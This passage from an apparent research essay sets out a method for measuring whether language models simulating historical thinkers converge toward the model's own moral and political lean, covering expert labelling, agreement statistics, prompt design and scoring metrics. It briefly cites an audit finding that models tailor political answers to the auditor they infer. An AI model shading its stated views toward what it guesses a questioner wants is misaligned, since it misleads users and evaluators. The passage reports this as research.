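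The most recent test, *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), is too small to settle much. Judges chatted with two participants at once and tried to pick out one of the paper's authors, whom they knew. In 7 of 10 rounds, they chose a simulation of the author over a friend who was also impersonating the author. When the simulation was paired with the real author, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The set topics, such as getting a baby elephant down from a skyscraper, also give participants little reason to reveal a moral opinion.

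Simulations look less accurate when their positions are compared directly with the real person's. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, simulated living people using each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their simulations. They scored accuracy as one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.83. The simulations averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the correlation between real and simulated answers averaged only 0.20.

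A score of 0.748 would look respectable without the other two figures, so a study of simulated thinkers needs the same comparison. If the model's answers as itself are nearly as close to Mill's labels as its answers as Mill, the persona prompt has added little. Each thinker also needs his own labels. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), the study of physicists and philosophers of science described earlier, the model's average for physicists came within 10% of the real average on 21 of 30 statements. The model was given little more than each physicist's field and career stage, so matching the average Kantian would be weak evidence that a model can simulate Kant.

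Even living people don't always give the same answer twice. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier study in which simulations predicted people's answers with 72% accuracy. That was 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, which was therefore about 82%. A living philosopher should answer the questions twice, some weeks apart, and the agreement between the two sets of answers is the most that a simulation can reasonably be expected to achieve.

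### What writings can settle

A passage can establish what a thinker said on a question at a particular time, so Mill's 1868 speech is strong evidence of his view on the death penalty. But Aquinas begins each article of his *Summa Theologiae* with objections he then answers, so a search for sentences on a topic can easily return a view he rejected. Thinkers also change their minds. Müller, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, notes that estimates from manifestos fluctuate more than those from surveys, whereas experts are vague about timing because they draw on what they know of a party's past. A specialist might likewise blend Marx's early views with those in *Capital*, so each question should give a date wherever the thinker's views shifted.

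A thinker's writings cannot establish what he would have said about something he never considered. Underwood and colleagues point out that a model of people's texts may not be a model of their minds, and the same doubt applies to a scholar's reading of the texts.

Some studies fill gaps in the evidence about a thinker with the general beliefs of the period. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses ten historical figures and five typical characters from particular eras. It treats a false claim as a character's belief if the character "or their contemporaries" would likely have endorsed it. This rule is sensible for claims about astronomy or medicine, but it can't work for rival thinkers such as Burke and Bentham, who were contemporaries, because the aim is to capture where they differed.

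### Collecting expert labels

When a thinker never addressed a question, the only option left is to ask people who know the thinker's work well. The following procedure is meant to keep their labels independent of the model and of one another.

1. Write out each question with the scale, the date and the version of the thinker, and give specialists the same fact sheet that the model will get.
2. Recruit about five specialists for each thinker, from inside and outside the tradition. For Aquinas, that means Thomists as well as historians of medieval philosophy who reject Thomism.
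3. Have the specialists label alone, before they see any model output or talk to each other.
4. Require a cited passage for every label, with a sentence or two on how the passage leads to the position.
5. Allow "cannot be determined" as an answer, separate from the midpoint of the scale.
6. Ask how confident the specialist is, from 0 to 100, and which other positions a competent colleague could defend.
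7. Once all the labels are in, ask the specialists for their own views on the same questions.
8. Calculate the agreement, then let the specialists read each other's passages and revise their labels. Keep both sets.

The Dennett experiment is the best argument for the third step. Experts on Dennett often mistook GPT-3's answers for his, so a specialist who has just read a fluent simulation of Aquinas may adjust a label to fit it. The label would then agree with the model partly because the model had influenced it.

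Citations let other scholars check a label and spot guesses based on reputation. Scholars may still disagree, as Toulmin and his critics did when they cited the same passage of Aquinas on abortion. "Cannot be determined" needs a clear definition, because people otherwise use the midpoint, 4, for it. A 4 means that the thinker would have found the case balanced or said that it depends, while "cannot be determined" means that his writings don't support any position over the others. Confusing the two would make thinkers look moderate without evidence that they were.

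Eight thinkers, 20 questions and five specialists per thinker require 800 labels, each with a citation, so a short list of well-chosen questions is better than a long one. Shi and Haupt avoided this work by using philosophers who had already answered a survey.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two specialists each go through 100 pairs of a thinker and a question. They label each pair "wrong", "permissible", "obligatory" or "cannot be determined", and they give the same label to 70. Their observed agreement is 0.70, but they would have matched on some pairs by luck. If each specialist uses each label 25 times, the chance that both happen to choose "wrong" is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. Adding up the four labels gives an expected agreement of 0.25. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

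κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained readers judging whether prompted imitations matched an author's style had a kappa of 0.58, while general readers had a kappa of 0.10.

The same 70 matches can give a much lower kappa. If the two specialists use only "wrong" and "permissible", and each chooses "wrong" 80% of the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.06. This could easily happen with a thinker who condemned most of the practices on the list, so a study should report the observed agreement alongside kappa.

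On a scale from 1 to 7, plain kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 the same as one between 1 and 7. Weighted kappa penalises larger differences more heavily. Krippendorff's alpha can too, and it also handles several specialists and missing labels. It makes sense to calculate agreement twice, first on whether the thinker's position can be determined and then on the position itself, using only the specialists who gave one.

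### Keeping disagreements in the data

Specialists will sometimes disagree for good reasons. Suppose five of them label the informed Aquinas on whether destroying a five-day-old embryo kills a human being. Three follow Haldane and Lee and answer 7, while two follow Pasnau and answer 1. The average is 4.6, which none of them holds. A majority vote gives 7, so a model that answers 1 gets the worst possible score even though two of the five specialists gave the same answer. It is better to record the label as a 60/40 split and carry that uncertainty through to the scores.

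Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin (2018), in *When Experts Disagree*, found a real case of this in a survey about European parties. On economic policy, some experts placed the French National Front far to the right and others on the left, probably because it combined nationalism with state intervention. Its average position was centre-right, about where the fewest experts had placed it. Poland's Civic Platform had a similar average, but the experts agreed on its position.

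Averages can also make opposed thinkers look closer together than they are. At the end of a scale, experts can only err towards the middle, so random mistakes pull the average inwards. In simulations by Lindstädt and colleagues, adding experts made the averages steadier but no less biased. They recommend using the median or the most common answer, which is good advice when a study needs a single number. But when they simulated a minority of experts who put some extreme parties at the wrong end of the scale, even those measures placed the parties too near the centre. Ecker et al. likewise found that disagreement among experts mattered more than their number.

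### Scholars who find their own views in the dead

Specialists can also project their own views onto a thinker, though the clearest evidence of projection comes from ordinary believers. Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012), in *How Christians reconcile their personal political views*, asked liberal and conservative American Christians what Jesus would think about present-day issues. The views the two groups attributed to him differed almost as much as their own. *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009) found that people's own positions correlated more closely with their estimates of God's beliefs than with their estimates of other people's beliefs.

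Ross and colleagues report limits to this projection. Conservatives acknowledged that their views differed from Jesus's on taxing the rich and the treatment of immigrants, and liberals acknowledged that theirs differed on issues such as abortion.

Scholars have read far more than the average believer and have to defend their readings to colleagues, so they probably project their own views less. Expert surveys of political parties are fairly reassuring on this point. De la Cerda et al. corrected expert placements for differences in how experts used the left–right scale, and the corrected scores correlated with the raw ones at about 0.99. But parties vote and publish programmes, which keeps experts' judgements close to the facts, and there is no comparable record to constrain a label for what Aquinas would have said about gig work.

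Opponents of a thinker may exaggerate how far the thinker's views are from their own. Voters on the far left and far right tend to place parties too close to the opposite extreme. A utilitarian might similarly describe Aquinas as stricter than he was.

Labels from scholars with opposed views can reveal both problems. Aquinas defended executions partly as a way of protecting the community. The Catholic Church now opposes the death penalty, in part because modern prisons can hold dangerous people securely. Specialists therefore have to judge whether Aquinas would still permit executions if he knew about those prisons. Suppose that those who oppose the death penalty put him at 2 on average, while those who accept it put him at 5, and that both groups agree about what he actually wrote. The difference must then come from how they extend his principles. Their own values may well have influenced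 their labels, but some scholars may instead have formed their views on executions by reading Aquinas. The most persuasive labels are the ones that go against the specialist's own position, such as one from a Thomist who rejects the death penalty but concludes that Aquinas would have kept it.

If all the specialists share the same values, kappa will be high whether or not their labels are right. The danger is greatest when those values match the model's default lean, because the labels and the simulated answers would then be biased in the same direction, and the study would count projection as accuracy. This is the main reason to recruit specialists from more than one department or tradition.

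Even unbiased specialists can only say what a thinker's principles support, and people don't always follow their principles where others expect. Mill defended the death penalty in a speech, but if that speech had been lost, many scholars would probably have guessed that a liberal reformer opposed executions, and they might have cited good passages for it. A study can estimate how often such guesses are wrong by including questions that the thinker answered in an obscure letter and asking specialists who don't know the letter to label them. It can also run the whole procedure on a living philosopher who seals the answers in advance. If specialists miss that philosopher's real position by a point and a half on average, a simulated Aquinas whose answer is one point from the specialists' label is not clearly wrong.

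## Recording the model's own position and the thinkers' answers

Once the expert labels are complete, an experimenter needs the model's answers as itself and as each thinker. The experimenter should collect both sets in the same way, changing only the character. If the model picks a number as itself but writes an essay as Aquinas, any difference between the answers could come from the format.

### Asking the model as itself

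To record the model's default lean, the experimenter asks it the same questions without giving it a character to play or any information about the user. The prompt contains the question, the answer scale and any fact sheet that the simulated thinkers will get. The experimenter starts a new conversation for each question, because an answer about abortion could influence the next one about embryo research.

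Each question should be asked more than once and in more than one wording. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested models on 239 policy statements from European voting advice tools. They wrote each statement six ways, including a negation and a version with the opposite meaning, and combined these with 12 different instructions. They sampled each of the 72 resulting prompts 30 times, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. A study of 20 moral questions could manage with far fewer, but it should keep the reversed versions. If a model agrees both that embryo research is permissible and that it is wrong, it is agreeing out of habit, and its answers don't show a position.

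Rewording a prompt changes a model's answers more than repeating it does. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. With randomness set to the minimum, the models gave nearly the same answers when a prompt was repeated. But when the researchers reworded an instruction to pretend to be a US voter, the new answers matched the old ones with a kappa of only about 0.7, and removing the instruction gave a similar figure.

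Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the models' positions barely depend on the wording. That conclusion is reasonable for a model's overall politics but less so for single questions. If a model supports about half of the proposals, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 85% of its answers match across wordings, so roughly 14 of the 92 answers in this test would have changed. A convergence study compares positions question by question, so it should record that the model has no stable lean on any question where a rewording reverses its answer.

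Refusals, like "cannot be determined" in the expert labels, need their own category and should not be scored as a 4. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked the models to answer "as an LLM", several declined to take a position, and the researchers counted this as a change in behaviour. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a study of how prompt construction affects political stance, leaves refusals out of the average and reports how common they were. Readers need both numbers, because the average may rest on the few times the model answered.

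Adding a sentence to the prompt can make the model commit to an answer. *The AIs seem like EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked models which jobs are morally best and added: "People disagree, but pick an answer using your best judgment." If the default prompt includes a sentence like this, the thinkers' prompts should include it too. Otherwise the model may seem more decisive as itself than as Mill simply because only the default prompt told it to pick an answer.

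### Why "You are an American" is not neutral

An experimenter who opens with "You are an American" to get the model to answer like an ordinary person has already given it a character. The model may then estimate what Americans think, which on the death penalty, for example, could differ from what it would say with no instruction. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models argued about moral dilemmas using invented identities that specified age, gender, nationality, class, ideology and personality. Some of these features significantly changed the models' initial positions. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being American, but it gives good reason to leave nationality out of the default prompt.

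Aldahoul and colleagues placed the models in three roles and got three different pictures of their politics.

| Role in the prompt | What the models answered | Where the models stood |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the House of Representatives | 1,221 floor votes | Spread between the two parties on the main left–right dimension, but liberal on civil rights |
| Supreme Court justice | 1,749 cases | All to the left of the moderate conservatives Roberts and Kennedy |
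| US voter | 46 survey questions | All on the Democratic side, some further left than the average strong Democrat |

The questions changed along with the role, so the table can't show how much of the difference came from the role alone. Aldahoul and colleagues describe all three results as "role-conditioned". They argue that a model has patterns of answers that depend on its role and instructions, rather than a single ideology. The default lean is the right pattern to compare with the simulated thinkers' answers, because the question is whether those answers resemble the Assistant's.

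*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found that a model can guess who is asking even from a bare question. The default lean is therefore best understood as the model's answer to someone the prompt doesn't identify.

### Where current models lean

Most of the evidence concerns politics, and most of it suggests that models lean left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* gave six leading models 1,540 questions from Pew surveys of Americans. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 that divided the parties most.

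A model's overall lean does not reliably predict its view on any one issue. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Mistral Large's answers were liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) used 20 scenarios instead of survey questions. In each, the pressure to take a side grows over four stages. One scenario begins with police cameras on the model's street and ends with a false accusation against the model's character. Three judging models rated each reply on ten traits, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

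Seven of the eight models scored between about 19 and 39. The paper gives three different scores for the eighth, Grok, ranging from −7.8 to −22.7. The −7.8 score did not differ significantly from zero.

The scoring makes those seven models look further left than they probably are. Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced reply as a check, and it scored +15.5. One likely reason is that the formula counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one, so hedging shifts a score to the left. Measured from the balanced reply instead of zero, the seven models lean left by about 4 to 23 points. The same formula would distort the scores of simulated thinkers by, for example, moving Aquinas to the right for sounding certain.

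The scenarios raised the models' average commitment to 4.5 out of 5, from 3.1 on direct questions. But a scenario that gives the model a street, a daughter or a job also gives it a character to play, and Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate the model's values from those of the role. Direct questions are therefore better for recording which way a model leans by default, with scenarios as a check on models that hedge.

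Political surveys don't cover most of what divides Kant from Bentham. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave a range of models the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers' views on the main questions in their field. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the models often agreed with one another where the philosophers were divided. The models favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, and their views tended to match those of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have. Freeborn describes the models as compressing the space of disagreement, but the answers they agree on need not be near the middle of a scale.

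*LLMs Views on Philosophy 2026* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the exercise with five runs per model. Every model in every run would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, and none would push a man off a footbridge to stop it. 83% of the models' answers favoured revising racial categories, compared with 32% of the philosophers'.

The two trolley answers are a useful pair for testing simulated thinkers. Bentham would presumably have both diverted the trolley and pushed the man. A simulated Bentham who refuses to push has moved towards the model's default lean, which in this case is not utilitarian.

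Models' default moral leans also differ between developers. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, which presents models with 100 everyday dilemmas and scores whether they favour duties or outcomes. Anthropic's Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok carried out almost anything users asked for. Projection becomes a much more convincing explanation if simulated thinkers shift towards Claude's own lean when Claude plays them and towards Grok's when Grok does.

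### Is a left lean inevitable?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that chat models lean left because developers train them to be helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment. Liberals put most weight on harm and fairness, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines leave out. Honesty means following the best evidence and expert consensus, and the far right more often rejects that consensus on climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff concludes that the lean is inevitable in models trained this way, and that researchers are wrong to treat it as a defect.

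The argument from honesty doesn't apply to most moral controversies, since evidence can't settle whether, for example, assisted dying is wrong. The argument from harmlessness depends on who counts as a victim. Haldane and Lee believe that destroying an embryo kills a human being, so a model trained to their idea of harmlessness would oppose embryo research. Developers' judgements about harm may well push models to the left, but Grok, which its developer xAI has promoted as an "anti-woke" alternative, suggests that different judgements could push them elsewhere.

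Hagendorff also says the lean appears to come from this later training and not simply from the text that models first learn from. Ceron and colleagues cast doubt on the claim about the initial text. They classified samples of the data used to train three families of open models. Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the text used to train base models, and 4.5 and 6.3 times as common in two datasets used for later training. In a test on news articles, their classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

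Across eight policy issues, positions in the training data correlated at 0.88 with the models' positions, and most of the base models already showed the link. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that the documents caused the lean. Aldahoul and colleagues found that three base models were fairly near the political centre and their chat versions were close to strong Democrats, which fits Hagendorff's account better. Both stages of training probably contribute. Neither study sorted documents or answers by moral theory, so it is unclear whether training text favours Mill over Aquinas in the same way.

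### The missing "strongly agree"

A model can make rival thinkers look closer together by avoiding the ends of the scale. The best evidence that models do this comes from a comparison with leading economists. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks these economists whether they agree with statements about economic policy. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) told 15 models to respond to 885 of these statements as expert academic economists.

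| Answer | Economists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | 0% |

The models almost never agreed strongly, but they disagreed strongly about as often as the economists did. They also chose "uncertain" less often than the economists, so they weren't simply favoring the middle of the scale.

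Suppose experts put Aquinas at 1 and Bentham at 7 on the statement "Research that destroys embryos is permissible", where 7 means strong agreement. A model that never gives a rating above 6 puts them at 1 and 6, so Bentham seems to have moved towards Aquinas. If the statement is reversed to "Research that destroys embryos is wrong", Aquinas should be at 7 and Bentham at 1, but the model puts them at 6 and 1, so Aquinas seems to have moved towards Bentham. If the model leans permissive by default, the second result looks like projection, even though it happened only because the model never gives a rating above 6.

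Averaging the two wordings stops the habit from favouring either side, but the thinkers still end up one point too close together. To measure the habit, the experimenter can include statements that everyone involved would fully endorse, such as that torturing a child for fun is wrong. If the model answers 6 as itself and as every thinker, then 6 is effectively the top of its scale. Labels such as "always permissible" may also work better than "strongly agree", because they describe a position rather than the strength of a feeling.

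Gürdal and Torul found more conviction in the models' explanations than in their choices. For each statement, they had a model write five sample justifications, one for each answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They converted these and each tested model's explanation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measured how similar the explanation was to each sample. If s<sub>k</sub> is the similarity to sample k, the probability of answer k is:

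p<sub>k</sub> = exp(s<sub>k</sub> / 0.01) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>j</sub> / 0.01)

The average of the five positions, weighted by these probabilities, gives a score between 1 and 5. Dividing the similarities by 0.01 makes the method very sensitive to small differences. If an explanation's similarity is 0.81 to one sample and 0.80 to another, the first sample's answer is rated about 2.7 times as likely. Gürdal and Torul report that moderate changes to this divisor did not affect their main findings. They also acknowledge that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the samples, was one of the models they tested. For simulated thinkers, the method would be useful as a check on the numbers the model chooses.

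The explanations are also some evidence against a uniform left lean. In 13 of the 15 models, they were closer to the views of market-oriented economists than to those of pro-intervention economists.

### Building the simulated thinker

The simplest persona prompt gives only the thinker's name, as in "Answer as Thomas Aquinas would". It tests what the model learned about the thinker in training and resembles what many users would type. It works less well for someone like Sidgwick, because the model may answer as a generic Victorian utilitarian.

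A short description can add the thinker's dates, tradition and main works. It should leave out anything that gives away an answer, so if a question is about embryo research, the description shouldn't mention that Aquinas condemned all killing of the innocent. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of simulated characters in education, describes prompts that also list a character's typical phrases. Such phrases would improve the imitation of a thinker's style but add nothing about the thinker's views, and they could encourage caricature.

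*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested whether longer biographies make simulated people more distinct, using seven models and 100 open-ended questions. Yao described the same 20 invented people at four levels of detail: an occupation, basic demographic facts, a profile of about 60 words, and that profile plus a life story of roughly 150 words. Yao then extracted the opinions from each answer and measured how far apart they were in meaning.

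Naming an occupation, as in "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the gain in diversity on most models. Adding age, race, gender and location reduced diversity on three of the seven models. The 60-word profile made almost no further difference to diversity, while the life story increased it modestly on all seven. Asking the model to consider diverse perspectives, or making its answers more random, had very little effect.

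Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that describing characters in more detail can make them more alike. They recorded a model's internal activity as it answered in character and measured the distance between the characters' activity patterns. On one large Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.38 when the prompt gave only age and gender to 5.90 with the most detailed descriptions. Characters with similar internal activity could still give different answers, so they also looked at behaviour. In a marketing test, prompts with only age and gender predicted people's responses with 62% accuracy, compared with 51% for detailed customer profiles written by experts.

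These studies used invented or typical people, and Yao measured the variety of opinions, not their accuracy. Kant's name alone gives a model far more information than a teacher's occupation. Adding a biography might still shift the focus from his ethics to details such as his daily walks, or make him sound like any other learned European. A study should therefore compare the name alone with one longer description, and give rival thinkers descriptions of equal length.

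The last option is to retrieve passages from the thinker's works and add them to the prompt. *LLMs4All* warns that models may invent arguments with no basis in verifiable sources and may favour a Western canon, so source texts could be especially helpful for simulating Confucius. The experimenter should supply complete arguments, so that the model doesn't mistake an objection in the *Summa Theologiae* for Aquinas's own view.

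Retrieved passages can also help explain an error. Suppose a simulated Marx demands a general ban on child labour. The experimenter adds the 1875 passage in which Marx rejected such a ban and asks again. If the simulation changes its answer, it probably lacked the passage or failed to recall it. If it still demands a ban, ignorance is no longer a good explanation, and projection becomes more likely.

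### Numbers, free text and probabilities

Forced choices, where the model must pick a number or a label, are the easiest answers to score, but models may respond to the layout of the options. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded one base model from a comparison because it always chose the first option. The experimenter should vary the order of the options and check that the answers stay the same. A forced choice can also make the model state a position when it would otherwise have said that the thinker's writings don't settle the matter, so the options should include "cannot be determined", as they did for the specialists.

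Free-text answers are closer to what a student would read, and they record the reasons as well as the verdict, which matters when a simulated Kant reaches the right conclusion for Bentham's reasons. But a person or another model has to score each answer.

With some models, the experimenter can also read the probability of each possible answer. After a prompt that ends "Answer:", the model might give a probability of 0.1 to "4", 0.3 to "5" and 0.6 to "6". The average position is then 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.5. This average can reveal a shift too small to change the most likely answer. The full distribution also distinguishes cases that have the same average. For example, a simulated Mill who is certain to answer 4 and one who is equally likely to answer 2 or 6 both average 4, but only the first holds a moderate position.

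Probabilities are harder to use with chat models, which may begin with a phrase such as "As Mill" instead of a number. If all the possible numbers have a combined probability of only 0.05, comparing their probabilities reveals little about what the model would normally answer. Many commercial models don't provide probabilities, and some reason at length before answering, so the probabilities depend on the reasoning that came first. For these models, the practical alternative is to sample answers repeatedly.

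Most studies should ask for a free-text answer that ends with a number, and use probabilities as an extra check where available. The model should follow the same steps when it answers as itself.

### Can a model judge the answers?

Hundreds of free-text answers are too many for most specialists to score, so researchers often have a judging model do it. They give the model the question, the answer and a description of each point on the scale. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), for example, 22 models placed arguments on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), or answered "NA" if an argument had no political content. Each model scored every argument five times.

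The experimenter should remove the simulated thinker's name and any obvious clues from each answer before the judge sees it. Otherwise, the judge may score an answer by "Aquinas" as strict based on Aquinas's reputation, which would make an inaccurate simulation look accurate. Using a judge from a different developer than the model under test is also safer.

Judging models are quite reliable when the categories are broad, but fine scales are harder for them. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), judging models' labels for the stance of 100 answers scored 91 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score from three judging models with the average rating from three people, on 100 answers and a seven-point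 scale. The correlation was 0.63, so the models' scores accounted for about 40% of the variation in the people's ratings. This check used the type of prompt on which the models had agreed least, so they may do better on other types.

People don't agree perfectly about such texts either. In the study by Ceron and colleagues, two annotators labelled documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on policy issues, with an average kappa of 0.66. A judging model that reached 0.66 with an expert on a similar task would be about as reliable as a second person. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people rated 200 free-text answers that judging models had also scored, and disagreed with one another about as much as the models did.

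Averaging over many answers removes much of this random error but not a consistent bias. The judge's political bias may matter less than it seems. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok matched people's ratings of 250 news segments about equally well, despite their different reputations. If a judge adds one point to every answer's score, including the default answers, the distances between thinkers stay the same.

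Bias in the judge would do the most damage if it differed between thinkers. Suppose the judge mistakes Aquinas's careful distinctions for doubt and scores him one point too permissive, but scores Bentham correctly. The measured distance between the two thinkers then shrinks by a point, even if the simulation was perfect. The correlation between the judge's scores and human raters' scores across all the answers could still be high, so the experimenter should also report the average difference between them for each thinker.

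To check the judge, people who know the material score perhaps 200 of the answers without seeing the judge's scores, with equal numbers from each simulated thinker and from the model answering as itself. The experimenter can also give the judge real passages in which the thinkers state a clear verdict, with the names removed. If the judge rates Mill's defence of the death penalty accurately but rates Aquinas's as less firm than it is, its scores can't yet be used to compare the two.

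Judges also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used two judges that agreed on 94% of labels overall but disagreed about light-hearted replies to a harmless question about pizza. The model Gemma's refusal rate on that question was 97% under the rule that combined both judges and 60% under one judge alone. A simulated Nietzsche who dodges a question with a joke would raise the same difficulty, so people should check a sample of the apparent refusals as well as the scored answers.

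## Scoring convergence

Each thinker has three numbers on every question: the expert label g, the simulated answer s, and the model's default lean d, which is the same for all thinkers. The arithmetic is easiest on a scale centered on zero, so −2 means always wrong, 0 means it depends, and +2 means always permissible. Subtracting 4 from a 1-to-7 rating and multiplying by 2/3 converts it to this scale.

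### Two thinkers and one question

Suppose experts place thinker A at +2 and thinker B at −2, and the model's default lean is +1. The simulated A answers +1.8 and the simulated B answers −0.2. The gap ratio is the distance between the simulated answers divided by the distance between the labels:

gap ratio = (s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>) / (g<sub>A</sub> − g<sub>B</sub>) = (1.8 + 0.2) / (2 + 2) = 0.5

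The model has kept half the real distance between the two thinkers. A ratio of 1 would mean it had kept the full distance, and a ratio above 1 would mean it had exaggerated their differences. The subtractions should keep their signs, because a negative ratio means the model has swapped the thinkers' sides.

The average answer minus the average label measures how far the thinkers shifted and in which direction, which the gap ratio doesn't measure. The labels average 0 and the answers average +0.8, so the thinkers have shifted by +0.8, in the direction of the default lean.

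The pull index gives each thinker's movement as a share of the distance to the default:

pull = (s − g) / (d − g)

For A, the pull is (1.8 − 2) / (1 − 2) = 0.2, and for B it is (−0.2 + 2) / (1 + 2) = 0.6. A pull of 0 means the answer matches the label, 1 means it reaches the default lean, and a negative pull means it moves away from the default lean.

The table compares this case with three others, all with a default lean of +1.

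| Case | Labels (A, B) | Answers (A, B) | Gap ratio | Shift of the average | Pulls (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward the default | +2, −2 | +1.8, −0.2 | 0.5 | +0.8 | 0.2, 0.6 |
| Compression | +2, −2 | +1, −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1, 0.33 |
| Caricature | +1, −1 | +2, −2 | 2 | 0 | undefined, −0.5 |
| Shift without convergence | 0, −2 | +1, −1 | 1 | +1 | 1, 0.33 |

The first two cases have the same gap ratio, and only the shift distinguishes them. In the compression case, A moved from +2 toward the midpoint and happened to land on the default lean, so its pull of 1 looks like complete projection. A third thinker with a label of +0.5, between the midpoint and the default lean, would distinguish the two, because compression would move it toward the midpoint and projection would move it toward the default lean.

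In the last case, the thinkers are as far apart as they should be, but both have moved one point toward the model's own position. This simulation would look accurate if a study reported only gap ratios.

If the model moved every thinker's answer the same share p of the way to its default lean, the gap ratio would be 1 − p, and the average would shift by p times the distance from the average label to the default. With p at 0.5, A and B would answer +1.5 and −0.5, for an average of +0.5. The first case in the table has the same gap ratio but a larger shift, because B's answer moved much further than A's. Uneven movement is worth checking for in real data because it suggests that the model simulates one side better than the other.

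### Gap ratios in existing studies

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, real physicists scored 4.3% higher than real philosophers of science on realism, the view that science describes the world as it is. Simulated physicists scored only 2.3% higher than simulated philosophers, so the gap ratio is about 0.53. Both simulated groups were also less realist than the real ones, by 7.7% for physicists and 5.6% for philosophers, so both shifted in the same direction by more than the gap between the real groups.

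Political simulations have mostly exaggerated the differences between rival groups. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to American surveys. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.39 to 2.23 times the real one. Within each party, however, the simulated answers varied too little, with a spread as low as 0.41 times the human figure. Shi and Haupt's simulations of philosophers were also too uniform.

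The most useful part of this study for scoring thinkers is a check that Bang and colleagues call the human floor. They computed the same ratios between two separate samples of real people and got values from 0.98 to 1.09 for the party gap. A simulated gap of 1.05 would therefore not be evidence of caricature. For historical thinkers, the experimenter can split the specialists into two panels, treat one panel's labels as a model's answers, and score them against the other panel's.

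A gap ratio depends on both the model and the persona prompt. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play American partisans and rate how warmly they felt about each party. With the full persona text, the simulated partisans were further apart than the survey respondents. As the researchers removed statements from the personas, the gap shrank and eventually fell below the real one. Testing only one prompt could therefore have shown either an exaggerated gap or an understated one.

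Averages across questions can also mislead. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) divided the spread of simulated answers by the spread of human answers, question by question, in 12 countries. On one question, the ratio was 0.00 for two models, including GPT-4o, meaning the simulated people all gave the same answer. On another question, some models had ratios above 1. Averaging two such errors could give a ratio close to 1, which would wrongly suggest that the simulated answers varied about as much as the human ones.

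Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured shift and spread separately. They built each of 14,000 simulated Europeans from 31 attributes of one real survey respondent, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as that person. Gemini's averages differed from the human averages by 0.44 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and GPT-5-mini's by 0.50. On most questions, the simulated answers were less spread out than the real ones.

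On whether children should learn obedience, both models moved the average answer toward disagreement, by 0.41 and 0.58 standard deviations. The persona alone also produced more variation than existed among the real people, so a model can shift the average answer to one side while exaggerating the differences between personas. The experiment did not include answers without a persona, so it can't show whether the shifts were toward the models' default views. The two models shifted in opposite directions on whether most people can be trusted, which rules out a bias common to all models on that question.

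### When the default is close to the label

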